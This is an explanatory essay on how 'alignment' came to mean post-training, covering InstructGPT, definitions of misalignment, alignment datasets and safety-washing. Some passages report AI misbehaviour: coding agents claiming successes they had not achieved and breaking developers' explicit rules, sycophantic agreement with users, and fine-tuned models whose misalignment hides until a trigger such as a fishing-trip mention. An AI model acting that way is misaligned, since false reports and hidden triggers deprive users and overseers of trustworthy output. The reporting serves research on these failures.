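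The most revealing results are on toxic language, where InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the request included an instruction to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. With an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity score, against 0.29 for GPT-3. The training had strengthened the model's response to both kinds of instruction, but there is little sign that it had made the model avoid toxic text without being told to.

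The researchers found no significant improvement in social bias. They gave the model two versions of a sentence, for example one with "he" and one with "she", and counted a strong preference for either version as bias. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT favored one version more strongly, and so scored as more biased. The researchers found no clear pattern in which versions it favored.

### The alignment tax

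RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests unrelated to customers' requests, a drop called an "alignment tax". The team recovered part of the drop with the last term of the objective, which mixes ordinary text back into the training. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the input, and higher is better for every score.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without ordinary text | RLHF with ordinary text |
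|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The remedy worked well on SQuAD and translation, more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag, and barely helped on DROP. On the smallest model, the team tried strengthening the penalty for drift instead, but even raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not repair the losses.

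The phrase "alignment tax" covers a falling score whether the model has lost an ability or only stopped using it. Worked examples help to tell these cases apart because they show the model what the test requires. With a few examples in the input, GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuAD and InstructGPT scored 69.9, so the remaining gap in the table probably came from InstructGPT not using an ability it still had. The version trained without ordinary text reached only 52.0 even with examples, so it may have lost some ability.

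*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reported another drawback of post-training. In almost every direct comparison, base models predicted human behavior better than their post-trained versions did. The average effects were small, but the gap widened over successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese models. The paper calls the match with human behavior "behavioral alignment", so in its terms post-training makes a model less aligned.

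Training the largest version of InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, while training GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. OpenAI wrote that a procedure using so little computation and data had a limited ability to teach the model anything new, so one could think of it as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

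### Could the model have done better?

OpenAI's idea of unlocking comes close to the test that Chen and colleagues had proposed for Codex six months earlier. Informally, a model is misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. A model that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. In an appendix, the researchers replaced the words in quotation marks with conditions. Suppose a model outputs B where its user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if it is capable of

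- outputting A instead, and
- telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model counts as "capable" of a task here if someone can get it to do the task with a clever prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than pre-training used, by altering its internals, or by any other technique that draws out an ability without adding one. It also counts if it succeeds at a larger task that would require the ability. The definition's conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. The researchers joked in a footnote that they didn't have room to describe the definition's problems.

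To test this, they used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug that let the program run but give the wrong answer. Then they asked Codex to solve each of the 158 problems after showing it three solved examples, which were sometimes correct and sometimes buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

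Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones, which shows that it was capable of better code and so meets the first condition. For the second, the researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognize an instruction to write correct code, and took this as evidence that it could tell when a user wanted such code. They also considered whether the buggy examples had disrupted the model, leaving it temporarily unable to do better. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code Codex had learned from is full of similar mistakes. That is reasonable, but they inferred it from the training data rather than testing it on the model.

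By this test, GPT-3 was misaligned with its users and InstructGPT much less so. In one published example, Ouyang and colleagues asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied in good French with three more writing assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story, although its fine-tuning data contained very little French. GPT-3 could also handle French requests when prompted more carefully, so the training had mainly changed how the model used an ability it already had.

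InstructGPT also passes this test when it obeys bad instructions. A user who asks for offensive text wants it, so a model that writes it is not misaligned by this definition.

The phrase about fine-tuning on far less data creates a larger problem. If a small amount of training fixes a failure, the fix counts as evidence that the model already had the ability. Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes a model on 2,000 of its own letters, and the model then writes good letters about insurance claims. Under the definition, the model was already "capable" of this, its earlier letters were a case of misalignment, and the company has done alignment work. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring that the technique draw out an ability instead of adding one. But applying that requirement means already knowing which of the two a technique does, which is what the definition was supposed to settle.

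Recent work has made that question more precise. Many researchers believe that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis, taking "alignment" in its commercial sense. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, kept the name for historical reasons but otherwise wrote that models are "adapted", to avoid confusion with the AI safety literature. They defined the complexity of a task, for a given model, as

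$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the performance someone wants, $\theta$ is the model, and $P_\theta$ is a computer program $P$ that can use the model. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the performance. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs that contained compressed examples, prompts or small changes to the model.

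The programs were often tiny. The base models solved between 3 and 30 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems, and a program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short email, brought the largest model to 72 percent. A program that small could hardly contain a method of arithmetic that the model had lacked. To get the best performance the team could reach with a base model of 7 billion parameters, a program had to be about 5 million bits long for arithmetic and 25 million bits, or roughly 3 megabytes, for instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either result.

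These figures support OpenAI's talk of unlocking, with two reservations. First, post-training raised the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach with a smaller model on instruction following from 50 to 71 percent, which suggests that it added some ability as well as drawing out what was already there. Second, the developers had included training material for both tests in the models' post-training, which could explain some of the effect. The team found no principled threshold for how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial, and declined to choose one. Anyone who applies the Codex test faces the same problem in deciding how much fine-tuning is "far less".

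### Understanding an instruction and following it

A critic of OpenAI's usage argued to Christiano that getting GPT to "better understand and follow instructions" was capability work. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its capability, although some people would call that alignment too. He said that training a model to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. This distinction follows from his 2018 definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which concerns an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability.

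By Christiano's test, InstructGPT's training was a mixture of alignment and capability work. GPT-3 answered the French request with more assignments of the same kind, which suggests that it recognized what kind of text it was reading and lacked only the tendency to comply. But the labelers had instructions to infer what a user meant when the request didn't make it explicit, and to reward answers that served that meaning. A model that learns from their choices may well gain knowledge about people that helps it guess what they mean. Nobody has divided InstructGPT's 85 percent into a part due to understanding and a part due to compliance. That would require knowing what GPT-3 had understood each time it failed to do as asked, and its failures look the same whether or not it understood.

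Researchers can now find some of the missing evidence by examining a model's internal activity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a fact off a model's internal activity, then checked whether the model's own answers reflected the same fact. One set of questions asked whether a statement was true, and some of the statements contained a "not". The probes could read off the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and their answers were much better after post-training. In this case, post-training got the models to use information that was already in them.

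Laubrock's other main test had the opposite result. He asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The probes could again distinguish the two, but the models' answers were poor, and on average post-training made them worse. In a further experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to ordinary fine-tuning data. These improved a model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its answers about chat messages, so that it tended to label human messages as AI and AI messages as human. Post-training can therefore either create or break the link between what a model represents and what it answers, and a small number of examples can determine which happens.

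The conclusion that post-training is mostly alignment in Christiano's sense depends on treating "represents" as "understands" and "answers" as "follows". The location of the changes inside the network makes that conclusion less certain. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a line of earlier research that placed the key to instruction following in a model's final layers. If so, post-training would act mainly on how the model expresses something it has already worked out. But in the two models that Laubrock could follow through each stage of training, the change in the authorship judgments came from the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, it showed up in the model's processing of the question, not of the text being judged. A change in how a model processes a question might reasonably count as a change in how it understands the question. Two models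 and one kind of judgment are not enough evidence to be sure, but they suggest that understanding and following may not be separate enough inside a network for Christiano's test to give a clear answer.

### Doing and wanting

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal on reward modeling with Leike, defines alignment by a model's motives. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he distinguishes "getting LLMs to do what we want" from "getting LLMs to want to do what we want". He counts only the second as alignment, since a model can also fail to do what we want because it doesn't know how. He writes that most AI researchers came to use the word for the first.

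Krueger recalls that GPT-3 would translate "apple" into French if its input began with a short list of translated fruit, and that with enough cleverness people could get it to do basically everything ChatGPT later did. He credits alignment techniques, including the training behind products like InstructGPT, with turning this unpredictable system into a product by teaching it to act as if it wanted to follow instructions. Whether it actually wants to is an open question. Krueger calls the problem of finding out "assurance" and considers it separate from alignment and possibly much harder.

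His test cannot settle whether InstructGPT's training is alignment work, because the reward in the training formula depends only on the request $x$ and the answer $y$. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims only at high scores receive the same reward if they write the same answers, so training does not favor the one that aims to help. Training might still happen to produce good motives, but the objective does not measure them. It is also doubtful whether a system like InstructGPT had any motives.

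InstructGPT's mistakes are no easier to interpret. When someone asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this because too many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned to favor hedging. The same answer could come from a model that was trying to get high scores or from one that sincerely wanted to help and had learned in training that people like modest answers. The team had a similar problem with honesty, which depends on whether a speaker believes what it says. They couldn't infer the model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true.

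Studying a model's internal mechanisms is only partly helpful. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) traced models' tendency to go along with a user's mistaken answer to particular attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. The same mechanism was already at work in the base model, and post-training had strengthened part of it. After post-training, the ten strongest heads in the early layers had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. That figure probably exaggerates the change, since the researchers picked those heads for their strength after post-training, but across all the early heads the effect was still about a third larger.

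This is a change in tendency, so it is not capability work, yet hardly anyone would call it an improvement in alignment. It also shows how far examining a model's internals can help in applying Krueger's test. The researchers could identify which components make the model agree with its user, but their measurements do not show whether the model wants to please, or wants anything.

### Purpose

The three tests are about the model, but in the tenth footnote of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues distinguish their work from ordinary commercial fine-tuning by the purpose of the people training the model.

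Other researchers were doing closely related training at the time and gave it other names. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced FLAN, described a gain in ability, since "zero-shot" refers to what a model can do without being shown examples. OpenAI presented much the same kind of change as a gain in alignment. The InstructGPT team compared its model with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of either model almost four times out of five, mainly, the team believed, because customers' requests were more varied and open-ended than academic tasks.

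OpenAI's researchers came close to treating alignment and capability work as interchangeable. They noted that RLHF had made their models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have, and concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was currently more cost-effective than training larger ones. They were comparing alignment and scale by a single measure, how useful customers found the result.

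The researchers' purpose still matters for judging a research program, because it affects what they study next and what they publish. But if one laboratory ran InstructGPT's training to learn about alignment and another ran the same training to win customers, the two models would be equally aligned.

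## What did the word come to cover as other researchers took it up?

OpenAI and Anthropic had explained at length why they applied "alignment" to their assistants. After ChatGPT came out, researchers elsewhere began training their own assistants, and many adopted the word without the explanation. By 2023 "alignment" could mean a stage of training, "alignment data" could mean almost any record of which answers people liked, and an "aligned" model could be any model that had gone through that stage.

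### A stage, a dataset, a property

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, a 2023 paper that set out the superficial alignment hypothesis, is one of the clearest examples of "alignment" used to mean a stage of training. It says of a pre-trained model that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Alignment in this sense could mean teaching a model a format, whereas Soares and Fallenstein had used the word in 2014 for getting a machine smarter than any human to pursue beneficial goals reliably.

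Researchers did not agree on where in training alignment began. Ouyang and colleagues used the word for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions, while *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) uses it for a step that comes after a model has learned to do so.

Researchers gave the data for this stage the same name. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it began training its reward models on public collections of human preferences while it gathered its own. Chalkidis reports that these included Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, as well as votes from Reddit and from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. He describes collections like the Stack Exchange one as alignment-related datasets. The people who cast those votes were rewarding useful replies about subjects such as software or grammar, and did not know they were helping to align a model.

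"Aligned" also became a label for the models themselves. Chalkidis summarizes research on political opinion in which "aligned" models tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, while "non-aligned" base models were closer to the views of moderates with low incomes. "Aligned" here means only that a model has had post-training. In Russell's sense, a model that favored the views of one prosperous group would be a doubtful case of alignment, and researchers would have to test whether a model was aligned before calling it that.

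### Counting the papers

Dönmez and Falenska (2026) made a rough count of alignment papers in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*. They searched 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two terms from a list including "alignment", "value", "feedback" and "preferences". They then used software to group these by topic and dropped the groups that were clearly about something else. Three annotators read the remaining 790 titles and abstracts and judged 497 of the papers to be about alignment, roughly one in 75 of the original collection.

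That figure doesn't count uses of the word. The search could miss a paper that mentioned alignment and none of the other terms, and the archive excludes the large machine-learning conferences. The researchers also don't give separate totals for each year, so the figure can't show how fast the usage grew.

Researchers used "alignment" for many different goals. Dönmez and Falenska looked more closely at 281 papers on text models that dealt with socially desirable behavior. The largest group, 75 papers, was about learning from preferences. Another 45 measured or reduced bias, and 32 were about safety, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The rest covered values, morals or culture (66 papers), fitting a model to its individual user (25), carrying good behavior over into other languages (21), and factual consistency in conversation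 (17). A few papers dealt with humor or wordiness. Annotators labeled what each paper was trying to align, and most often used the label "underspecified".

Some of these aims conflict. A paper on personalization would report an improvement in alignment when a model gives its user what that user wants, while a paper on jailbreaks would report one when the model keeps refusing a determined user.

### An empty signifier

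Ouyang and colleagues had already remarked that the definition of alignment "has historically been a vague and confusing topic". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, offered a theory of why the vagueness lasts. An "empty signifier", a term they took from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, is a word with no fixed referent, which different groups fill with their own meanings. Such a word can rally people who disagree, because nobody objects to it in the abstract. Laclau distinguished it from a "floating signifier", whose meaning shifts with context. He thought empty signifiers have more to do with power, since groups that succeed in imposing their own meaning can present a particular interest as everybody's.

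As evidence, Kirk and colleagues collected rival accounts of what AI should be aligned with. Their list includes:

- people's standards, wants, motives, goals, intents or expectations
- their preferences, whether revealed by what they do, stated in words, or idealized
- norms of communication
- values, or what some papers call "social" alignment
- the avoidance of harm and suffering, or of a catastrophe in the far future.

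They argue that people can use the word without specifying any values only while they discuss it in the abstract. To train a model, somebody has to decide which behavior to reward, hire raters and write their instructions. Asking which values the model is aligned with then means asking whose values they are.

Nearly everything on the list concerns whether an AI does, or tries to do, what some group of people wants or would approve of, so "empty" is a little strong. A faster chip or a larger vocabulary does not make a model more aligned in any of these senses. Laclau's milder term, the floating signifier, describes most of the research papers better, because the word usually has a definite meaning within each paper, even if a reader has to work it out from the instructions to the raters. "Empty" suits sentences about aligning AI "with human values" without saying which humans or which values.

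### One pair of answers, four datasets

Kirk and colleagues proposed that researchers report two choices whenever they collect alignment data. The first is which dimensions of behavior they ask raters about, which can be broad, such as which answer is better, or specific, such as which is more honest. The second is who defines those terms. Under a prescriptive approach, researchers write detailed guidelines and treat departures from them as mistakes. Under a descriptive approach, raters use their own understanding, and researchers treat their disagreements as information.

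For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a text telling his boss he is ill, so he can go to a concert. Answer A is a short, convincing message. Answer B declines to write the lie and offers a message asking for the day off. Two raters, Maya and Tom, compare the answers. Maya thinks adults can run their own lives, and Tom dislikes lying.

| Dimensions | Definitions | What the raters have to decide | What they choose |
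|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Descriptive | Which answer is better, with no guidance | Maya picks A and Tom picks B |
| Broad | Prescriptive | Which answer is better, where "better" means doing more of what the user asked | Both pick A |
| Specific | Descriptive | Which answer is less harmful, with no definition of harm | Maya calls it a tie and Tom picks B |
| Specific | Prescriptive | Which answer is less harmful, where helping to deceive anyone is a harm | Both pick B |

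A model trained on the second dataset learns to write the lie, and a model trained on the fourth learns not to. With the other two, what the model learns depends on how many raters think like Maya and how many like Tom. Under this usage, all four would be alignment datasets and the models trained on them would be "aligned".

The descriptive approach keeps disagreement in the data, but ordinary RLHF then removes most of it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B in the first dataset. A reward model of the kind OpenAI used would learn to give A a 60 percent chance of winning by scoring it about 0.4 higher than B. The reinforcement learning step then pushes the language model toward whichever answer scores higher. With OpenAI's drift penalty of 0.02, and leaving aside the extra training on ordinary text, the training objective reaches its maximum only when the odds of A over B are more than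 600 million times what they were at the start. Training stops long before that point, but it pushes the model toward siding with the 60 every time.

Kirk and colleagues found real datasets for each combination. A website where visitors see two models' answers and choose the better one, with no further guidance, is broad and descriptive. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries is broad and prescriptive, since OpenAI asked raters which summary was best but explained in detail what makes one good. Google gave raters of one chatbot a definition of safety based on the company's AI principles, which is specific and prescriptive. The datasets from Askell and colleagues and from Bai and colleagues are specific and descriptive, because the researchers named helpfulness and harmlessness and largely left raters to interpret them.

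The boundaries are blurry, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. Chalkidis notes that the instructions Bai and colleagues gave their raters did explain the objectives, with good and bad examples, which makes the dataset less descriptive than its place in the grid suggests. The oddest case is *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values* (2022), in which raters judged how far a text was "aligned" with a human value such as morality, without being given a definition of "aligned".

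Kirk and colleagues do not recommend one cell over another. They worry that a company's local choice may be mistaken for a universal one. They add that the broad and descriptive approach carries this risk too, because it can look democratic even when the raters are a few American crowdworkers or whoever happens to visit a website. They think such influence could be more dangerous when it is disguised.

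### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

InstructGPT is the best-documented case, because the paper by Ouyang and colleagues has a section on whom they were aligning the model to. The groups they named included about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors were paid and worked under instructions, which influenced their choices. They agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had chosen at random between two answers. Most comparisons went to only one contractor, so the researchers usually could not tell which answers people would have disagreed about.

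The researchers, and through them OpenAI, also influenced the training. They wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had an influence too, through the requests they sent. The team warned that a customer's interests may differ from those of the people who use the customer's product. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks.

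These influences do not form a single set of preferences. A labeler saw only the text of a request, and had to guess what a stranger wanted and what the researchers would consider a good reply. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had shown how to align a model to a specific group for a specific application. They did not claim that it was the right group, and thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences. They suggested that developers might train models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, although even those models could affect people outside the group whose preferences they adopt.

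Later research was rarely as careful. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 highly cited papers on value alignment and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. It also found that 91 percent did not specify whose values, and 82 percent used preferences in place of values.

Those percentages are approximate, because two readers often judged the same paper differently. They agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values at all. The sample also leans toward preference-based methods, because Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four works on learning from human feedback, including those by Ouyang, Askell and Bai. A paper about a faster way to learn from preferences may not need a theory of values, but then it doesn't need the phrase "human values" either. Dönmez and Falenska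 recommend that researchers who have measured only general preferences avoid the phrase unless they can justify the step from preferences to values.

### What developers disclose

Chalkidis asked the same kind of question about the companies. He looked in the papers, technical reports and model cards of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions about each, such as who chose the objectives, who the raters were and what happened to the data.

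All six families had much the same objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Chalkidis traced these to Anthropic's 2021 criteria and found that no developer had seriously challenged them, although several had added concerns such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and flattery of the user.

Companies using the same list had different priorities. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training data, while Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a request could lead to a problematic response. Alibaba's report on Qwen 3 describes "preference alignment" as improving the model's "helpfulness, engagement, and style". Ouyang and colleagues had given something close to engagement as an example of what a customer might want but its users might not.

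For half of the model families, Chalkidis found no statement of who had chosen the objectives, and he concludes that the development team most likely chose them on behalf of its employer. Most developers did not claim that their objectives represent human values. The exceptions were Alibaba, in its report on Qwen 2, and Anthropic, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the written principles it uses in training.

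He also graded the detail of each answer from 0 to 4. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever provided much detail, mainly in 2022 and 2023. Among the projects he surveyed, only Anthropic's had released its preference data, about 160,000 comparisons. Later reports gave much less information about raters, or none. Chalkidis suggests several reasons, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of data written by models. His data can't distinguish between these reasons, and he relied mainly on technical documents, so he may have missed rules that a company had published elsewhere. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that as the word "aligned" became more common, readers of these reports had less information about whom a given model was aligned to.

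### A pseudo-concept?

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute in China, thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor documentation. In a 2026 essay, two years after defending the idea of value alignment, he calls it a "pseudo-concept", a term that survives because it eases a widespread anxiety, not because it explains anything.

Wang's argument has three parts. First, values cannot be a stable target because, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and have no common measure. Second, AI cannot be aligned with humanity because humanity has no spokesperson, so a few private companies write down values in its name, which Wang calls "value ghostwriting". Third, AI also influences people. Those who write and talk with it every day may pick up the preferences in its output, which would make the values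 it is supposed to learn partly its own product. Wang wants to replace alignment with deliberation, in which everyone with a stake takes part and the target stays open to revision. Among other things, any document that claims to represent human values would have to disclose who drafted it and how they settled conflicts.

The part about humanity is the strongest, and Ouyang and colleagues had conceded most of it in 2022. It counts against claims to speak for everyone, but not against more modest claims, such as that a model follows its user's instructions or matches the choices of a named group. Berlin's point is weaker as an objection to engineering. People who accept that honesty and kindness can conflict still decide what to tell a friend about a bad haircut, and an assistant could learn to make similar decisions without a common measure of the two. The third part shows that the target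 changes, which is a reason to keep checking it.

Deliberation would not remove the need for alignment in a narrower sense. If a citizens' assembly agreed on how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion, someone would still have to get the chatbot to answer that way and check that it did.

Wang's essay also shows how the broad usage can lead a writer to conflate two different projects. He treats the closing of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was working on systems smarter than people, as a sign that value alignment has failed as a concept. He then extends that conclusion to RLHF, which companies use every day and which does change how models behave. Both projects are called alignment, but the team's closing is little evidence about RLHF. His translator agreed that humanity is not a single subject and that influence runs both ways, but thought the essay was too harsh on alignment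 researchers.

### Two meanings of "misalignment"

The term "misalignment" has spread just as widely. Two papers from 2026 use it for failures that have almost nothing in common.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents. They defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. They considered only what developers asked for and meant, leaving out values because chat logs are poor evidence of them. A language model flagged possible episodes, and a second pass discarded those without good evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes.

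In 38 percent of these episodes the agent broke an explicit rule, for example by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. In 27 percent it misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. An episode could fall into more than one category. In about nine cases out of ten the result was extra effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage.

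*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The paper shows that mixing in harmless training data, which appears to remove the effect, may only hide it.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they took a model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, which they call "alignment training".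 The model then passed the standard tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code it had seen earlier.

Dubiński and colleagues would not count the endlessly scrolling page as misalignment, because it was not malicious or harmful. The method of Tang and colleagues would miss a dangerous suggestion for the fishing trip if the user were happy with it, because nobody would have objected. It would also miss a security hole that no developer noticed, the sort of failure Chen and colleagues had worried about in 2021.

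Chen and colleagues would also have objected to the coding study because they did not count a lack of ability as misalignment. Tang and colleagues count 18 percent of their episodes as faulty implementation, meaning incorrect code, and some of those failures may be ordinary incompetence. Other findings are closer to the older concerns. In 23 percent of episodes the agent misreported its own work, for instance by claiming a success it hadn't achieved. Although the overall rate of misalignment fell over time, false reports and broken rules made up a growing share of what remained.

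### The rise of "post-training"

"Post-training" has become a common, more neutral name for this stage of training. Lambert, who has helped build several open chat models, dates the change to 2024. By then developers were using many more steps than OpenAI's original three, and RLHF was one of several methods. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another method rewards a model when a program can confirm that its answer is right, as with a mathematics problem or code that has to pass a test. Few people would describe training a model to solve mathematics problems as alignment, so the whole process needed a broader name.

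Lambert gives only one practitioner's account, but the companies' own reports are consistent with it. In the passages Chalkidis collected, Google already refers to "post-training recipes" for the first Gemini, in a report he dates to 2023. Meta and Alibaba used the term in 2024. By 2025 OpenAI was using it as a verb, writing of GPT-5 that "we post-trained our models to reduce sycophancy".

Lambert places side by side two statements of the same idea that also show the change. The LIMA team wrote in 2023 that "alignment" teaches a model which format to use, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "post-training" brings out what the model already knows.

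"Post-training" is now a common name for the whole stage, but it has not replaced "alignment", and nobody appears to have counted how often researchers use each. Many now treat alignment as the part of post-training that deals with how a model behaves rather than how well it reasons. Alibaba's "preference alignment" is an example. Dubiński and colleagues use both terms in one paper, and Lambert's own course on post-training has a lecture called "Direct Alignment". An advantage of "post-training" is that it accurately describes what a company did to a model whether or not the training worked.

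### The case for a broad word

A broad label also has its uses. The field of ethics includes arguments about whether moral statements can be true, studies of what people in different societies believe, and rules for allocating donated organs. "I work on ethics" is a vague description of someone's work, but it is more specific than "I work on philosophy". Similarly, "alignment" covers work on preventing AI from seizing control, understanding what happens inside a model, and getting an assistant to do as its users ask. These problems overlap, and a result in one area may help in another. A shared name makes it easier for researchers to find each other's work.

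This is a good argument for giving a field a broad name, though it doesn't justify using the adjective "aligned" as broadly. "Ethics" can be vague in the name of a university department, but a shopper who sees "ethical" on a bag of coffee needs to know whether it refers to the growers' pay, the forest or the packaging. Readers of a report that calls a model "aligned" need the same kind of detail. Dönmez and Falenska ask researchers to specify what they are aligning, to what, and for whom. The InstructGPT paper largely did this in 2022, in less than two pages.

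## What do critics mean when they call this safety-washing?

Critics say that the broad use of "alignment" is vague and that companies profit from the vagueness, because they can report product improvements as progress on safety. They call this "safety-washing", which means presenting work or products as contributing more to AI safety than they do. Critics make several versions of this complaint, accusing people of different things, and each version needs different evidence.

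### Butterflies and hotel towels

Adam Scholl proposed the term in July 2022 by analogy with "greenwashing", the environmentalists' word for misleadingly presenting a company as green. His example was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it. AI alignment was attracting money and attention, so Scholl expected more people to pass off their projects as alignment work. He thought this had already begun, and gave the example of a new company that planned to train language models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The company's argument, as Scholl understood it, was that the work would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences. He admitted that he had talked to nobody at the company and knew only what was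 on its website.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word, since a reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Scholl acknowledged that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up surely care about it.

An essay of January 2023 listed things a company might do to overstate its concern for safety:

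- choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrate on that
- talk about "safety" but mean other things the public wants, such as an AI that is unbiased and not hateful
- set up a safety team and show it off to the press, but give it little power
- promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The essay warned that such behavior confuses people about what matters, leads some to work for companies they would otherwise avoid, creates a false sense of security, and gives companies less reason to reduce the real danger. The complaint about "alignment" mostly combines the first two items. On this view, companies chose an approach that also improves chatbots, then described it with a word many people associated with preventing a catastrophe.

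### Lying, self-deception and mislabeling

People who use the term disagree about whether it implies bad intent. In an argument over a research fellowship at Anthropic, one participant said that "accidental safetywashing" made as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming, because people rationalize what they do. They had different accusations in mind. The term could mean that a company says things it knows to be false, that its researchers sincerely believe what is convenient for their employer, or that a label misleads people regardless of intent.

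To prove that a company lied, a critic needs evidence of what people there believed when they made a claim, such as internal messages or testimony. Court cases may eventually produce such evidence. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence. No court has yet tested the states' allegations, which concern the safety of a product rather than the use of the word "alignment".

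The early papers suggest that companies did not use the word "alignment" to deceive people deliberately. Askell and colleagues wrote that they did not claim to have achieved their goal, and OpenAI told its customers that InstructGPT was far from fully aligned. A company trying to fool people would have had little reason to publish either statement. Later conduct is less reassuring. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. This does not show that the companies were insincere when they made those commitments.

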